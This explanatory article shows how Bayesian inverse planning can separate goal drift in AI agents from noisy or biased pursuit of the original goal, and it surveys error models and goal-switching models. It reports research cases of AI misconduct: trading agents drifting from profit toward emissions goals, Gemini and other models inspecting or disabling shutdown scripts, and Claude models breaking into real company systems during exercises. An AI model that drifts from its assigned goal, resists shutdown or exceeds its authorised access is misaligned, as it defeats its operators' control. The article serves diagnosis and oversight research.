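# Drifted goal or noisy pursuit of the original goal: comparing the two by Bayesian inverse planning

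## When an agent departs from its task: changed goal or mistakes

Bayesian inverse planning is a method for inferring an agent's goal from its actions. The observer models how an agent with each possible goal would act, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each goal is, given the observed actions. Cognitive scientists have used the method to explain how people interpret one another's behaviour. It applies equally to AI agents, which sometimes stop following their instructions.

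*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) begins with a woman who is walking along a street, then stops, turns round and runs back the way she came. An onlooker could explain this same movement in three ways. She may still be heading for her original destination but moving erratically, she may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have just finished an errand that nobody noticed, such as posting a letter, and be hurrying to her next stop.

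Suppose a language model manages a share portfolio. Its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of its context, includes the goal of maximising profit. For several quarters it buys the most profitable stocks, but then it starts buying stocks in low-emission companies, which earn less. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studies goal drift, an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time, in a simulated market of this kind. The agent is under pressure to adopt the competing goal from news articles and stakeholder emails, but it never receives an order to switch. All four models tested drifted to some degree. The study scores drift by where the agent puts the money, and this score can be the same whether the agent has adopted a new goal or is still pursuing profit and choosing badly.

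### From a goal to a prediction

To compare the two explanations, an observer needs the probability of every action under each one. The usual tool is the Markov decision process, a description of a decision problem that lists the possible states of the world, the actions open to the agent, how those actions change the state, and the rewards or penalties that follow. The effects of an action can be uncertain. In golf, an example from Baker and colleagues, the state includes the ball's position, each stroke carries a penalty of one, and the player cannot be sure where a difficult shot will land.

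The woman's street can be simplified to five squares in a row, with a café on square 1 and a station on square 5. She stands on square 3 and can step left or right. A reward function represents her goal as numbers. If she wants the station, each step has a reward of −1 until she gets there. A policy is a rule that gives her action, or her probability of each action, on every square. The planner maps her goal to her policy, and it includes all her competence, biases and errors. If her goal is the station, a perfect planner produces the policy "always step right", while a clumsy one might produce "step right four times out of five".

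Baker and colleagues use a planner with one adjustable number, the rationality parameter β. Each action's probability is proportional to exp(β × value), so a higher β makes better actions more likely. From square 3, the station is two steps away if she goes right and four if she first steps left. She steps right with probability 0.88 when β = 1, 0.55 when β = 0.1, and 0.5 when β = 0.

Bayes' rule then runs from actions to goals:

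P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The planner supplies the likelihood, P(actions | goal, environment). The prior, P(goal | environment), is how probable the goal was before she moved, and the sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose the café and the station are equally probable at first and she steps left. If β is 1, the probability of the café rises from 50% to 88%. If β is 0.1, meaning the observer expects more mistakes, it rises only to 55%. Much of the difficulty in telling drift from error arises because an observer who expects more mistakes learns less about the goal from each action.

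Nobody can write out such a table of values for a realistic office task. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses a language model to approximate the probability of each action. The goal still determines the reward, and the observer still compares goals by their relative likelihoods. The method also infers what the agent believes, since an agent that sees only part of its surroundings can act sensibly on false beliefs about them.

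### The two hypotheses

Let g₀ be the assigned goal, g′ some other goal, and π(a | s; g, β) the probability that an agent with goal g and rationality β takes action a in state s.

Under the drift hypothesis, the agent's actions follow π(a | s; g₀, β) up to some step t\* and π(a | s; g′, β) after it. β is high throughout, so the agent is competent both before and after the change.

Under the error hypothesis, the agent keeps its original goal g₀ throughout but pursues it unreliably, so every action follows π(a | s; g₀, β) with a low β.

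Under either hypothesis, the probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of its steps. A constant low β predicts mistakes from the start, so several quarters without any count against it. A later run of purchases that all lean in the same direction also counts against it, because low β describes random errors, which are drawn independently at each step and have no consistent direction. Real agents also make many systematic errors, which repeat in one direction because they have a lasting cause, and modeling those requires a different planner.

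Neither hypothesis comes with its numbers filled in. The observer does not know g′, t\* or β, and so averages the probability of the record over their possible values, weighting each by its plausibility beforehand. The result is the hypothesis's marginal likelihood, and the comparison takes this form:

P(drift | actions) / P(error | actions) = [P(drift) / P(error)] × [P(actions | drift) / P(actions | error)]

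The left side gives the posterior odds. The first bracket is the prior odds, and the second is the Bayes factor, the ratio of the two marginal likelihoods. If someone thinks drift is twenty times less likely than error and then finds a Bayes factor of 40 in favour of drift, their posterior odds are two to one for drift.

People who sort incidents by hand reason in the same way, but without the numbers. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collects public reports of AI systems apparently working against their users, and it instructs its classifier to assume mundane error when in doubt, which works much like prior odds that favour error. A coding agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete may have an objective of its own, or it may have misunderstood or forgotten the request. *Scheming in the wild* describes the boundary between the two as inherently blurred. It also predicts that error will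 become a less plausible explanation for some behaviours as models improve. In inverse-planning terms, a low β becomes less plausible for a capable agent.

### What "goal" means here

Whether a language model has goals is disputed, but the comparison does not depend on the answer. It uses "goal" in the sense of the intentional stance, a strategy for predicting behavior that the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes in *True Believers* (1981). One treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs and desires. One starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward as needed, which is roughly what lowering β does. The strategy works on chess computers and even, modestly, on thermostats.

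Dennett went further and held that any system this strategy reliably predicts is a believer in the fullest sense. His *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) counts such a system as an intentional one "whatever its innards". Inverse planning does not need that claim, and Arike and colleagues, who cite Dennett, likewise make no claims about their agents' internal states. Without that claim, saying that the goal has changed means that a different reward function now predicts the actions better.

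*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness is not an objective measure and indicates only how well a formal model fits a system, so a judgment that an agent's goal has drifted depends on which models are compared. Fitting a model is harder for language models than for animals because, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out, an observer can assume a dog feels hunger and fear and use that to infer its beliefs, whereas a language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain.

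*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that one underlying state was enough to reconstruct the most capable models' behaviour across 16 different prompts with high fidelity. This is somewhat encouraging, but the result concerns beliefs in a limited set of decision problems and does not show that one goal would fit a long run of actions equally well.

### Other explanations

A Bayes factor compares only the hypotheses included in the analysis, so it favours one of them even if both are poor. An apparent change of course has at least four other possible explanations.

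The woman's errand is a subgoal that the observer doesn't know about. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) reran the trading simulation with newer models, and in one condition the system prompt gave the agent two goals in sequence, first to minimise emissions and then to make a profit. Anyone who saw the first-phase trades and knew only about the profit goal would mistake the agent's obedience to its instructions for drift.

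A misread instruction is harder to catch, because an agent that has misunderstood its task can pursue the wrong thing consistently and well. The error is systematic, so it looks like a new goal. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, examines such a case. Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through maths problems when a message warned that its next request for a problem would shut it down. It had been told in advance to allow the shutdown, and it complied at once in 84% of 1,000 runs. In the rest, it did things that look like self-preservation, such as inspecting the shutdown script or trying to disable it. Compliance rose to 100% once the team stated that the shutdown instruction took precedence over the maths, and it stayed there when they added that the model would be wiped and replaced.

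The team took this as evidence of ambiguous instructions, though not as proof that no such drive exists. One reader objected that the model may well have recognised that staying switched on was useful and simply given explicit orders more weight. However, Palisade Research, which first reported the behaviour, found that clarifying its own prompts did not completely remove it. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Several models sometimes subverted the shutdown to finish a task, at rates that varied with the strength, clarity and placement of the instruction to allow shutdown.

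Competence can also decline over a run, so that β starts high and falls. This explains how an agent can start well and make mistakes later without any change of goal. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, distinguishes actions that become less correct from an objective that silently shifts, though it treats the two failures as related. The word "drift" does not settle which failure is meant. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) includes "long-horizon drift" in its list of agent mistakes, but uses it to mean losing logical coherence over a long chain of steps, which is closer to declining competence than to a new goal. It lists "misread the goal" separately.

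Finally, the system may have no stable goal. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) assign this possibility a probability. They describe a "device" directly by its outputs for given inputs and an "agent" by the function it optimises, then use Bayes' rule to infer from behaviour alone which description fits. A trading model that copies the behaviour already filling its context would be a device in this sense, and Arike and colleagues found suggestive evidence that such pattern-matching contributes to drift.

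In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) give broader reason to take seriously the possibility that an agent departs from its task by mistake. They ran models on the same tasks many times and split the errors into bias, which recurs across attempts, and variance, which differs between them. Variance made up a larger share of the errors the longer the models reasoned and acted.

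### What turns on the diagnosis

Random error and a changed goal need different repairs. When Hägele and colleagues pooled several answers to the same question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number pooled, but bias did not change. Averaging or retrying therefore helps against random error but not against a goal the agent holds in every attempt. Averaging is also often impractical when nobody can undo the agent's actions. Hägele and colleagues interpret bias as consistent pursuit of the wrong objective, but that reading is too narrow here because a consistent mistake is also bias. If averaging fails, random error is a less likely explanation, but we still have to decide between drift and systematic error.

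*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) similarly distinguishes tasks a model sometimes completes from tasks it always fails. Steering the model back towards the usual successful sequence of tool calls helps most with the first kind, where the model has the ability but its execution varies.

A different remedy helps an agent that has lost track of its plan. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, Arjmandi (2026) gave a game-playing agent an external store of committed plans. The agent abandoned its plan at essentially every step without the store and never with it. The evidence is thin because it comes from a handful of runs on one game, and the agent never completed a level.

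The two hypotheses also predict different future behavior. To predict future actions, Baker and colleagues average the predictions of each possible goal, weighted by its posterior probability, so a mistaken diagnosis leads to a mistaken forecast. Suppose the portfolio's owner replaces the trading model with a more capable one that behaves the same way apart from making fewer mistakes. Profits should recover under the error hypothesis, whereas under the drift hypothesis the agent gets better at cutting emissions.

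A new diagnosis can call for a different remedy even when nobody suspects that the agent's goal has changed. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In July the company had called the first three incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept stating that their environment was simulated. It then reran one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

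Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of the task, and found no goals beyond the assigned one. Isolating the test environment would have addressed the failure as first described. Because of the revised account, the company also added pre-release tests for these behaviours. It concluded, too, that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

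## Models of how an agent makes mistakes

Almost any behaviour is compatible with the claim that the agent made mistakes, if the claim doesn't specify what kind. If a trading agent told to maximise profit buys a low-emission stock, it may have ordered the wrong stock by accident, looked only one quarter ahead, or misread a price. Each of these mistakes leads to different purchases later. The error hypothesis therefore predicts nothing until the observer chooses a planner that makes a particular kind of mistake, and this choice can decide the comparison. If the chosen planner almost never makes an ordinary blunder, such a blunder will count as strong evidence that the goal has changed.

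### The Boltzmann rule

Most work on goal inference uses the planner behind the walking woman's probabilities, the Boltzmann rule:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

The value of action a in state s, written Q(s, a), is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then keeps pursuing its goal. The observer calculates each action's probability by dividing its exp(β Q) by the sum of exp(β Q) over all available actions. With two actions, the agent picks the worse one with probability 1 / (1 + exp(β × difference)), where "difference" is the gap between their values.

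Suppose the trading agent has to choose between two stocks, and count reward in thousands of dollars.

| β | Chance of buying the worse stock if it earns $1,000 less | Chance if it earns $4,000 less |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 12% |
| 1 | 27% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 12% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2 in a billion |

The figure of 12% appears twice because scaling the rewards has the same effect as scaling β by the same factor, in this case four. A value of β therefore can't be interpreted without the units of reward, and an observer who has estimated it on one task can't simply use it on another.

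The last column shows the rule's first big assumption, which is that the odds of a mistake shrink exponentially as the value the agent would lose by it grows. This is reasonable for an agent that recognizes when the stakes are high and takes more care, but much less so for one that doesn't foresee the loss.

Random-utility models, which are common in marketing research, are another way to model noisy choice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a 2024 critique of preference-based methods, mentions them. In these models, the agent adds a random amount to the value of each option and picks the option with the highest total. If the random amounts are independent and follow the same Gumbel distribution, the result is the Boltzmann rule again. Other distributions make large mistakes more or less common.

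The Boltzmann rule also does not describe an agent that is still learning which actions are rewarded. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) treats Boltzmann rationality as a model of an inability to optimise. It models learning separately, by replacing Q with the agent's current estimate of Q and assuming that this estimate converges to the true Q. Such an agent's mistakes should fade as its estimates improve. Suspected drift usually shows the reverse pattern, in which the agent starts well and later departs from its task.

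### Lapses

Some mistakes have nothing to do with the stakes. Psychophysicists, who measure how well people and animals detect stimuli, call them lapses: a moment's inattention, or a finger on the wrong button. *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses* models them as a mixture. On most trials the choice depends on the stimulus, and on the rest it comes from a fixed distribution whatever the stimulus was. In the terms used here, with lapse rate ε and n available actions, the simplest version is:

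P(a | s) = (1 − ε) × [Boltzmann probability of a] + ε / n

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing agents by asking people which of two short video clips showed better behaviour. They assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because human raters have a constant probability of error even when one clip is far better than the other.

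Whether the model of mistakes includes lapses can change the diagnosis of drift. Suppose β = 1 and the agent takes an action that earns 10 units less reward than the only alternative under the assigned goal, but 10 units more under another goal. If the goal hasn't changed, the Boltzmann rule gives this action a probability of about 1 in 22,000. With a 10% lapse rate, the probability is about 1 in 20. The action therefore favours the other goal by a factor of 22,000 without lapses and 19 with them. Someone who initially thought drift a thousand times less likely than error would now think drift more likely under the model without lapses, but would still think error more likely under the model with them.

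Lapses are easiest to spot on easy choices, which an attentive agent should always get right. In psychophysics, leaving lapses out of the model can bias the estimate of the observer's sensitivity. The rationality parameter β plays the corresponding role in inverse planning. If the model omits lapses, a few blunders on easy choices lower the estimate of β for every choice, and the analyst then learns less from all the agent's other actions. A planner can contain several kinds of error at once. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, builds simulated teachers with a rationality parameter β, a discount factor that makes them short-sighted, and a fixed probability of giving the wrong answer.

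### Mistakes that persist

The Boltzmann rule's second big assumption is that errors are independent between steps, and adding a lapse rate does not remove it. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) derives from the rule that once the observer knows the goal and the current state, the agent's earlier actions do not help predict its next one. The paper describes a commuter with three routes to work. Route B is the best, but the commuter takes route A four days running. With the goal held fixed, the Boltzmann rule still predicts route B for day five.

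Suppose the rule gives route A a 10% chance each day, independently of the other days. Four days of route A then have a probability of 1 in 10,000, so the explanation that the commuter secretly wants to pass a bakery on that route looks much better. Now suppose that the commuter settles on one route and keeps to it, with a 10% chance that the route is A. Four days of route A then have a probability of 1 in 10. The evidence for the bakery is a thousand times weaker only because the errors are now correlated across days.

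Laidlaw and Dragan's own model follows the second pattern. It gives each whole policy π a probability proportional to exp(β J(π)), where J(π) is the policy's expected total reward. The agent draws a policy once and sticks with it, and the observer uses Bayes' rule to infer which one. They tested the model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. On all three kitchen layouts, the Boltzmann rule predicted the players' moves no better than random guessing, even though the goal of the game was known. The distribution over policies did almost as well as a model trained on a large amount of human play, and it adapted to each player within a recording of under three minutes. Laidlaw and Dragan point out that a planner that can't explain people's behavior when their goal is known is unlikely to recover an unknown goal.

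Language models break the independence assumption in at least two ways. One is that a mistake makes later mistakes more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running total, adding the number for one word per turn. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. If a model had an independent 99% chance of getting each step right, 86% of its runs would still be free of errors after 15 turns. For Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main experiment, fewer than 50% were. To find out why, they rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen fraction were wrong. The more errors a model had in its history, the less accurate it was at turn 100. Larger models were no less susceptible, though recent models that reason before they answer were not affected.

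So a model without that protection can slip once by chance and then get steadily worse, with no change of goal behind the decline.

The other way an agent can go wrong is to make a single early mistake and never revisit it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and most faults were wrong decisions or fabricated facts. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on the contradiction. A language model did the annotation. The figures show how long a mistake can last, but not how often agents make such mistakes, because the sample contains only failures.

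Wang and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. If the agent's errors were independent, it failed 81 separate times to do something more useful, but a lasting false belief would explain those turns as fairly sensible waiting after a single failure.

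Wang and colleagues also sketch a simple model of dependent errors, which an observer could use as part of a planner. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability 0.03, and a contaminated run fails for good with probability 0.05 or recovers with probability r. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps if agents never recover, and about 60% do if r is 0.25. These numbers are illustrative, but the model predicts that mistakes should come in clusters, which a model with a constant error rate can't predict.

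Hägele and colleagues use repeated runs to separate random from systematic error. This separation is harder when a random mistake persists through a run. Suppose an agent misreads its instructions in one run out of five and then acts on the misreading until the end. The error appears largely as variance across runs, but it is systematic within the one run that the observer is trying to diagnose.

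### An agent that plans only part of the way

A person who locks themselves out of the house has usually walked quite competently to the door and closed it. Their mistake was in the plan. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) model agents of this kind, which try to plan well but can think only so far ahead. Their simulated agent works as follows:

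1. At each step the agent checks whether its current plan covers the situation it is in. If so, it takes the next planned action without further thought.
2. If the plan has run out, or something unexpected has happened, the agent draws a search budget, the maximum number of states it will examine. The budget comes from a negative binomial distribution with two parameters: after each state the agent carries on with probability q, and it gives up at its r-th failure to carry on. With r = 2 and q = 0.95, the average budget is 38 states.
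3. The agent searches forward with a noisy version of A\* search, a standard planning algorithm. It scores each candidate state by adding the cost of getting there to a rough estimate of the distance left to the goal. Ordinary A\* always explores the state with the lowest score. This agent chooses at random, with probability proportional to exp(−score / search noise), so it usually explores a promising state but not always the best one.
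4. When the search reaches the goal or uses up the budget, the agent stops and adopts the path to the last state it selected. Often this is a partial plan that ends somewhere short of the goal.
5. The agent carries out that plan and returns to the first step.

The exponential in the third step has the same form as the Boltzmann rule, but the randomness now affects which possibilities the agent considers. Because one plan produces several actions, mistakes come in runs that all head the same way. If the consequences of a mistake lie beyond the point where the search stopped, how severe they are doesn't affect how likely the mistake is. The agent can therefore confidently take a disastrous action that a Boltzmann agent with the same goal would almost never choose.

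Inferring a goal with this planner is harder, because the observer sees the agent's actions but not its plans. An exact answer would require summing the probabilities of every plan the agent might have had. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues approximate it with an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search. It starts with a collection of guesses, each consisting of a possible goal and a simulated agent pursuing it. When a new observation arrives, the algorithm moves each simulated agent forward one step, replanning only if its plan has run out, and gives more weight to the guesses that match what the real agent did. When a few guesses hold most of the weight, it discards low-weight guesses and copies high-weight ones. It can then revise guesses, either by proposing a goal near the agent's latest position or by replanning from the point where a simulated agent and the real one diverged.

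In a pilot study, eight people watched ten paths through a maze, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful, and judged which goal the agent was pursuing. The algorithm's inferences correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a Boltzmann baseline. On one path, the agent picked up a first key, then turned back for a second one that it needed to reach a blue gem. When it turned back, both the people and the algorithm switched to the blue gem. The baseline kept giving high probability to a yellow gem, because an agent with Boltzmann noise quite often undoes its last move, which made turning back weak evidence about the goal under that model.

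Eight people is a small sample, and agreement with them doesn't show that the algorithm is right. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also checked the algorithm against the true goals, including cases where the agent did not plan as the algorithm assumed. Three-quarters of the way through each path, it ranked the true goal first in 73% of maze problems when its assumptions matched the agent, and in 79% when the paths came from five human players. In a block-stacking task the figures were 87% and 73%. The worst result was 43%, for block-stacking agents that used a much cruder estimate of their distance from the goal. The algorithm can therefore tolerate some error in its model of the planner, but a badly wrong model makes it much less accurate.

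### Confused goals, short-sighted plans and slips

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) extends this planner so that the agent can make mistakes at three levels.

The top level is the goal. At each step, with probability ε_g, the agent confuses its original goal with a similar one, or recovers from an earlier confusion. For example, someone stacking lettered blocks to spell "fiery" may for a while have "firey" in mind. The middle level is the plan, which the agent makes with the limited budget and noisy search just described. The bottom level is the action. With probability ε_a, which is a lapse rate, the agent chooses at random among the available actions other than the one it planned.

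Confusion at the top level has features of both a drifted goal and noisy pursuit of the original one. While it lasts, the agent competently pursues something other than its assigned goal, but the original goal remains in place and the agent tends to return to it. In the block-stacking experiment below, the best-fitting ε_g was 0.2, so an episode of confusion would last five steps on average. A permanent change of goal needs a different model.

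The first experiment, Doors, Keys and Gems, used a maze where an agent tries to collect one of three coloured gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key opens only one door. Alanqary and colleagues recruited 20 people online and analysed the answers of 18. Participants watched 16 paths, which paused at intervals so they could choose the gem or gems the agent most likely wanted. Some paths were optimal. Others contained a few false steps, a short-sighted plan that forced the agent to turn back, or a plan that left the gem permanently out of reach. Goals in the maze are simple, so the full model here included only planning mistakes and slips. Its inferences correlated with the average human judgment at 0.87, higher than those of the Boltzmann rule or a version with either kind of mistake removed.

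In the most informative path, the agent wants the red gem, which is behind two locked doors. It has one key, and two more are elsewhere in the maze. It goes straight to the first door, uses its key, then walks to the second door and gets stuck.

When the first door opens, people become confident that the agent wants the red gem, though they can see that the agent will never reach it. The bounded planner gives the same answer, because an agent that thinks only a few steps ahead would open the door to get closer to red but would have no reason to open it if it wanted something else. Under the Boltzmann rule, however, the probability of red falls at this point and that of yellow rises, because yellow is now the only gem the agent can reach without a key.

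This happens because the rule assumes that the agent knows the full long-term value of every action. Spending the key is the worst thing an agent that wants red could do, since it makes the goal unreachable, but it is only a detour for an agent that wants yellow. The rule makes serious mistakes less likely than minor ones, so yellow is the better explanation. Lowering β weakens this inference without reversing it, because spending the key remains less likely for an agent that wants red until β reaches zero, where the action provides no evidence about the goal.

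So a planning mistake has turned into evidence for a different goal. The same thing could easily happen with a language-model agent. Suppose the trading agent puts all its cash into a fund because it has the best return this quarter, but can't sell it for a year and so misses a much better opportunity. An agent whose goal is profit would not have bought the fund if it had foreseen this. An observer who assumes that the agent did foresee it will look for some other objective that the fund serves, and a larger loss will make the observer more convinced that there is one.

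In the second experiment, Block Words, the agent's goal itself was uncertain. The agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five English words, reading from top to bottom. Alanqary and colleagues recruited 32 people, analysed data from 27, and showed each of them 10 of 16 stimuli. The full model, which now included all three kinds of mistake, correlated with their judgments at 0.86. In one case the agent means to spell "pear" but builds "paer". People settle on "pear" as soon as all four letters are in the tower, and remain confident while the agent corrects itself. The Boltzmann rule favours "reap" because moving the blocks one at a time onto a new pile reverses their order, which turns "paer" into "reap" in four moves, while "pear" takes six.

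The Boltzmann rule matched people slightly better than the full model on the maze paths that contained only slips. It also did well on the short-sighted plans in Block Words, probably because the agent had to undo only one or two actions. A simple model of random error is good enough when mistakes set the agent back only a little and it quickly repairs them. It fails on mistakes that set the agent back a lot or last a long time, which are the ones that lead people to suspect drift.

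The Boltzmann rule best matched people's judgments in the maze with a β of 0.125, the lowest value that Alanqary and colleagues tried. At that setting, an agent choosing between a step towards its goal and a step away from it goes the wrong way 44% of the time. In Block Words the best β was 2, sixteen times higher. An observer who uses β to account for every kind of mistake can end up describing a competent but short-sighted agent as acting almost at random.

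The Boltzmann rule is also hard to apply in practice because it requires a value for every state the agent could reach. Alanqary and colleagues note that eight blocks have about 400,000 feasible arrangements, so in their experiments they computed values only for the states that appeared in the observed paths.

These correlations measure agreement with human judgment, and the researchers chose the parameters to maximise that agreement. The full model still led under most other parameter settings, so overfitting doesn't seem to explain its lead. Participants could say surprisingly little about the mistakes themselves. Asked afterwards about the last two stimuli, they noticed a mistake in 81% of the mazes that contained one and in 70% of the Block Words cases, but they correctly identified slips only 20% of the time. People can evidently infer an agent's goal despite an error without being able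 to say what kind of error it was. This is a problem for anyone who plans to sort agents' failures by asking human reviewers to label them.

### Biases with a direction

In all the planners so far, mistakes come from randomness. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) study mistakes that an agent would make even without randomness. Their main example is hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to value rewards less the later they come, with value falling fastest at short delays. A reward at delay d is worth 1 / (1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets the strength of the bias.

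With k = 1 and delays measured in days, the agent values $100 now at 100 and $110 tomorrow at 55, so it takes the $100. It values $100 in 30 days at 3.2 and $110 in 31 days at 3.4, so it prefers to wait for the $110. On day 30, it changes its mind and takes the $100.

Evans and colleagues put such agents in a small town with a vegetarian café and two doughnut shops. Alice prefers the café overall and takes the shortest route there, which passes a doughnut shop. Near the shop, the immediate pleasure of a doughnut outweighs the more distant benefit of the café, and she goes in. Evans and colleagues call her a Naive agent because she didn't foresee this. Beth has the same preferences but is a Sophisticated agent. She knows what would happen on the short route, so she takes a longer one to avoid the shop.

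One set of preferences and one constant bias produce Alice's whole path, although it looks almost like a textbook case of drift. The first part fits the café as her goal, the second part fits the doughnuts, and the change happens at a clear moment. Random error explains the path poorly because she walks efficiently throughout, so an observer who compares drift only with random error will choose drift.

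The wrong error model can also reverse the inferred preference over several trips. Evans and colleagues tested an example in which an agent went to a doughnut shop twice and once took the long way round to a café. Under a model with only random noise, the agent is inferred to prefer doughnuts, and the café trip is a random error. Under the model with time inconsistency, the probability that the agent preferred the café was 0.59, since someone who prefers doughnuts has little reason to take a long detour to avoid the doughnut shop. Of 50 people shown the same trips, 54% also thought the agent preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points either way, so this is not a clear majority, and the evidence from the three trips is ambiguous. Still, the result shows that many people don't simply assume that the most frequent choice is the preferred one.

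An agent with a false belief can also seem to change its mind. For example, it may walk to the noodle shop without knowing that the shop is closed, then eat at the café instead. When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain walks like Alice's and Beth's without telling them what the agent knew, false beliefs and plain preferences ranked above time inconsistency, both in people's answers and in the model. Temptation explains Alice's path only if she prefers the café to the doughnut shop, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts, and few combinations of values meet that condition.

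The table sets out the kinds of error discussed so far, assuming in each case that the assigned goal has not changed for good.

| Type of error | What controls it | Behaviour it predicts | How easily it passes for drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boltzmann noise | β | Frequent cheap mistakes and very few costly ones, in no consistent direction | Not easily over a long record |
| Lapses and slips | ε, or ε_a | Occasional blunders at the same rate whatever the stakes | Easily for a single costly blunder, if the observer's planner has no lapse rate |
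| Fixed habit | A policy the agent draws once | The same inefficient action whenever the situation recurs | Easily, unless the record shows the habit from the start |
| Errors that breed errors | Number of earlier mistakes in the context | A good start, then growing clusters of mistakes with no common aim | Easily by timing, less so by direction |
| Short-sighted plan | r, q and search noise | Several purposeful actions, then turning back or getting stuck | Very easily when the agent can't undo the mistake |
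| Temporary goal confusion | ε_g | Competent pursuit of something close to the assigned goal, then a correction | Very easily until the correction comes |
| Hyperbolic discounting | k | Reversals when a tempting option is close, and sometimes detours to avoid it | Very easily on a single run |
| Lasting false belief or misread instruction | What the agent believes | Sensible actions given the belief, even when evidence against it is available | Very easily, and for as long as the belief lasts |

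## Models in which the goal can change partway

To represent the drift hypothesis rather than temporary goal confusion, the observer needs a model in which the goal itself can change and stay changed. Baker and colleagues built one to explain how people interpret paths like that of the woman who turns round in the street, and compared it with three alternatives.

### Four explanations of an indirect path

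All four models assume Boltzmann noise and differ in what they allow the goal to do.

- M1 gives the agent one fixed goal. Every departure from the shortest path is noise, so M1 can fit an erratic path only with a low β.
- M2 lets the goal change after any action, with switching probability γ.
- M3 keeps the final goal fixed but lets the agent visit a subgoal on the way, with prior probability κ.
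- H is a simple heuristic that ignores everything except the latest move and assumes that the agent wants whatever it has just moved towards.

M1 and H are both special cases of M2. M2 reduces to M1 when γ is 0, because the goal can never change. It reduces to H when γ is 1, because the goal can change arbitrarily after every action, so earlier moves provide no evidence about the current goal.

Comparing M1 with M2 is a simple case of comparing error with drift. Suppose the woman walks efficiently towards the station, then turns and walks efficiently to the café. M1 can explain the second half of her walk only as a string of accidents, whereas M2 can keep β high and assume one improbable event, a change of goal. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) describes people's inferences as a trade-off between unlikely deviations from the shortest path and a change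 of goal.

M2 is broader than the drift hypothesis because it allows any number of goal changes, including a return to the original goal. It also includes β, so part of a detour can still be explained as error. Inferring the goal is easier in M2 than when watching a language-model agent, because the possible goals are few and known in advance.

### Updating a belief about a goal that may have changed

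The agent has either the assigned goal or a new one, and b is the observer's belief that it now has the new one. The observer does two calculations for each action.

Before looking at the action, the observer allows for a change of goal since the previous one. The agent has the new goal if it already had it and kept it, or if it had the assigned goal and switched:

p = (1 − γ) × b + γ × (1 − b)

The observer then applies Bayes' rule to the action itself. If the action is L times as probable under the new goal as under the assigned goal, the belief becomes:

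b = L × p / (L × p + 1 − p)

Suppose γ is 0.05 and the observer starts out certain that the agent has its assigned goal. The agent then takes five deviant actions in a row, each four times as likely under the new goal as under the assigned one. For the first action, p is 0.05 and b is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.95), or 0.17. Repeating the two calculations for the other four actions gives b values of 0.51, 0.81, 0.93 and 0.97. The assigned goal is still much more likely after one deviant action, but the two goals are about equally likely after two, and after four there is little doubt that the agent has the new goal.

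The ratio of four depends on how error-prone the agent is assumed to be. If the agent has two options and each goal favours a different one by the same amount, halving β reduces the ratio from four to two. The belief after five deviant actions is then 0.74 instead of 0.97.

If γ is 0, b stays at 0 whatever the agent does, because the observer has ruled out a change of goal. If γ is 0.05, b levels off at 0.98 however many deviant actions follow, because the agent may always have just switched back to its original goal.

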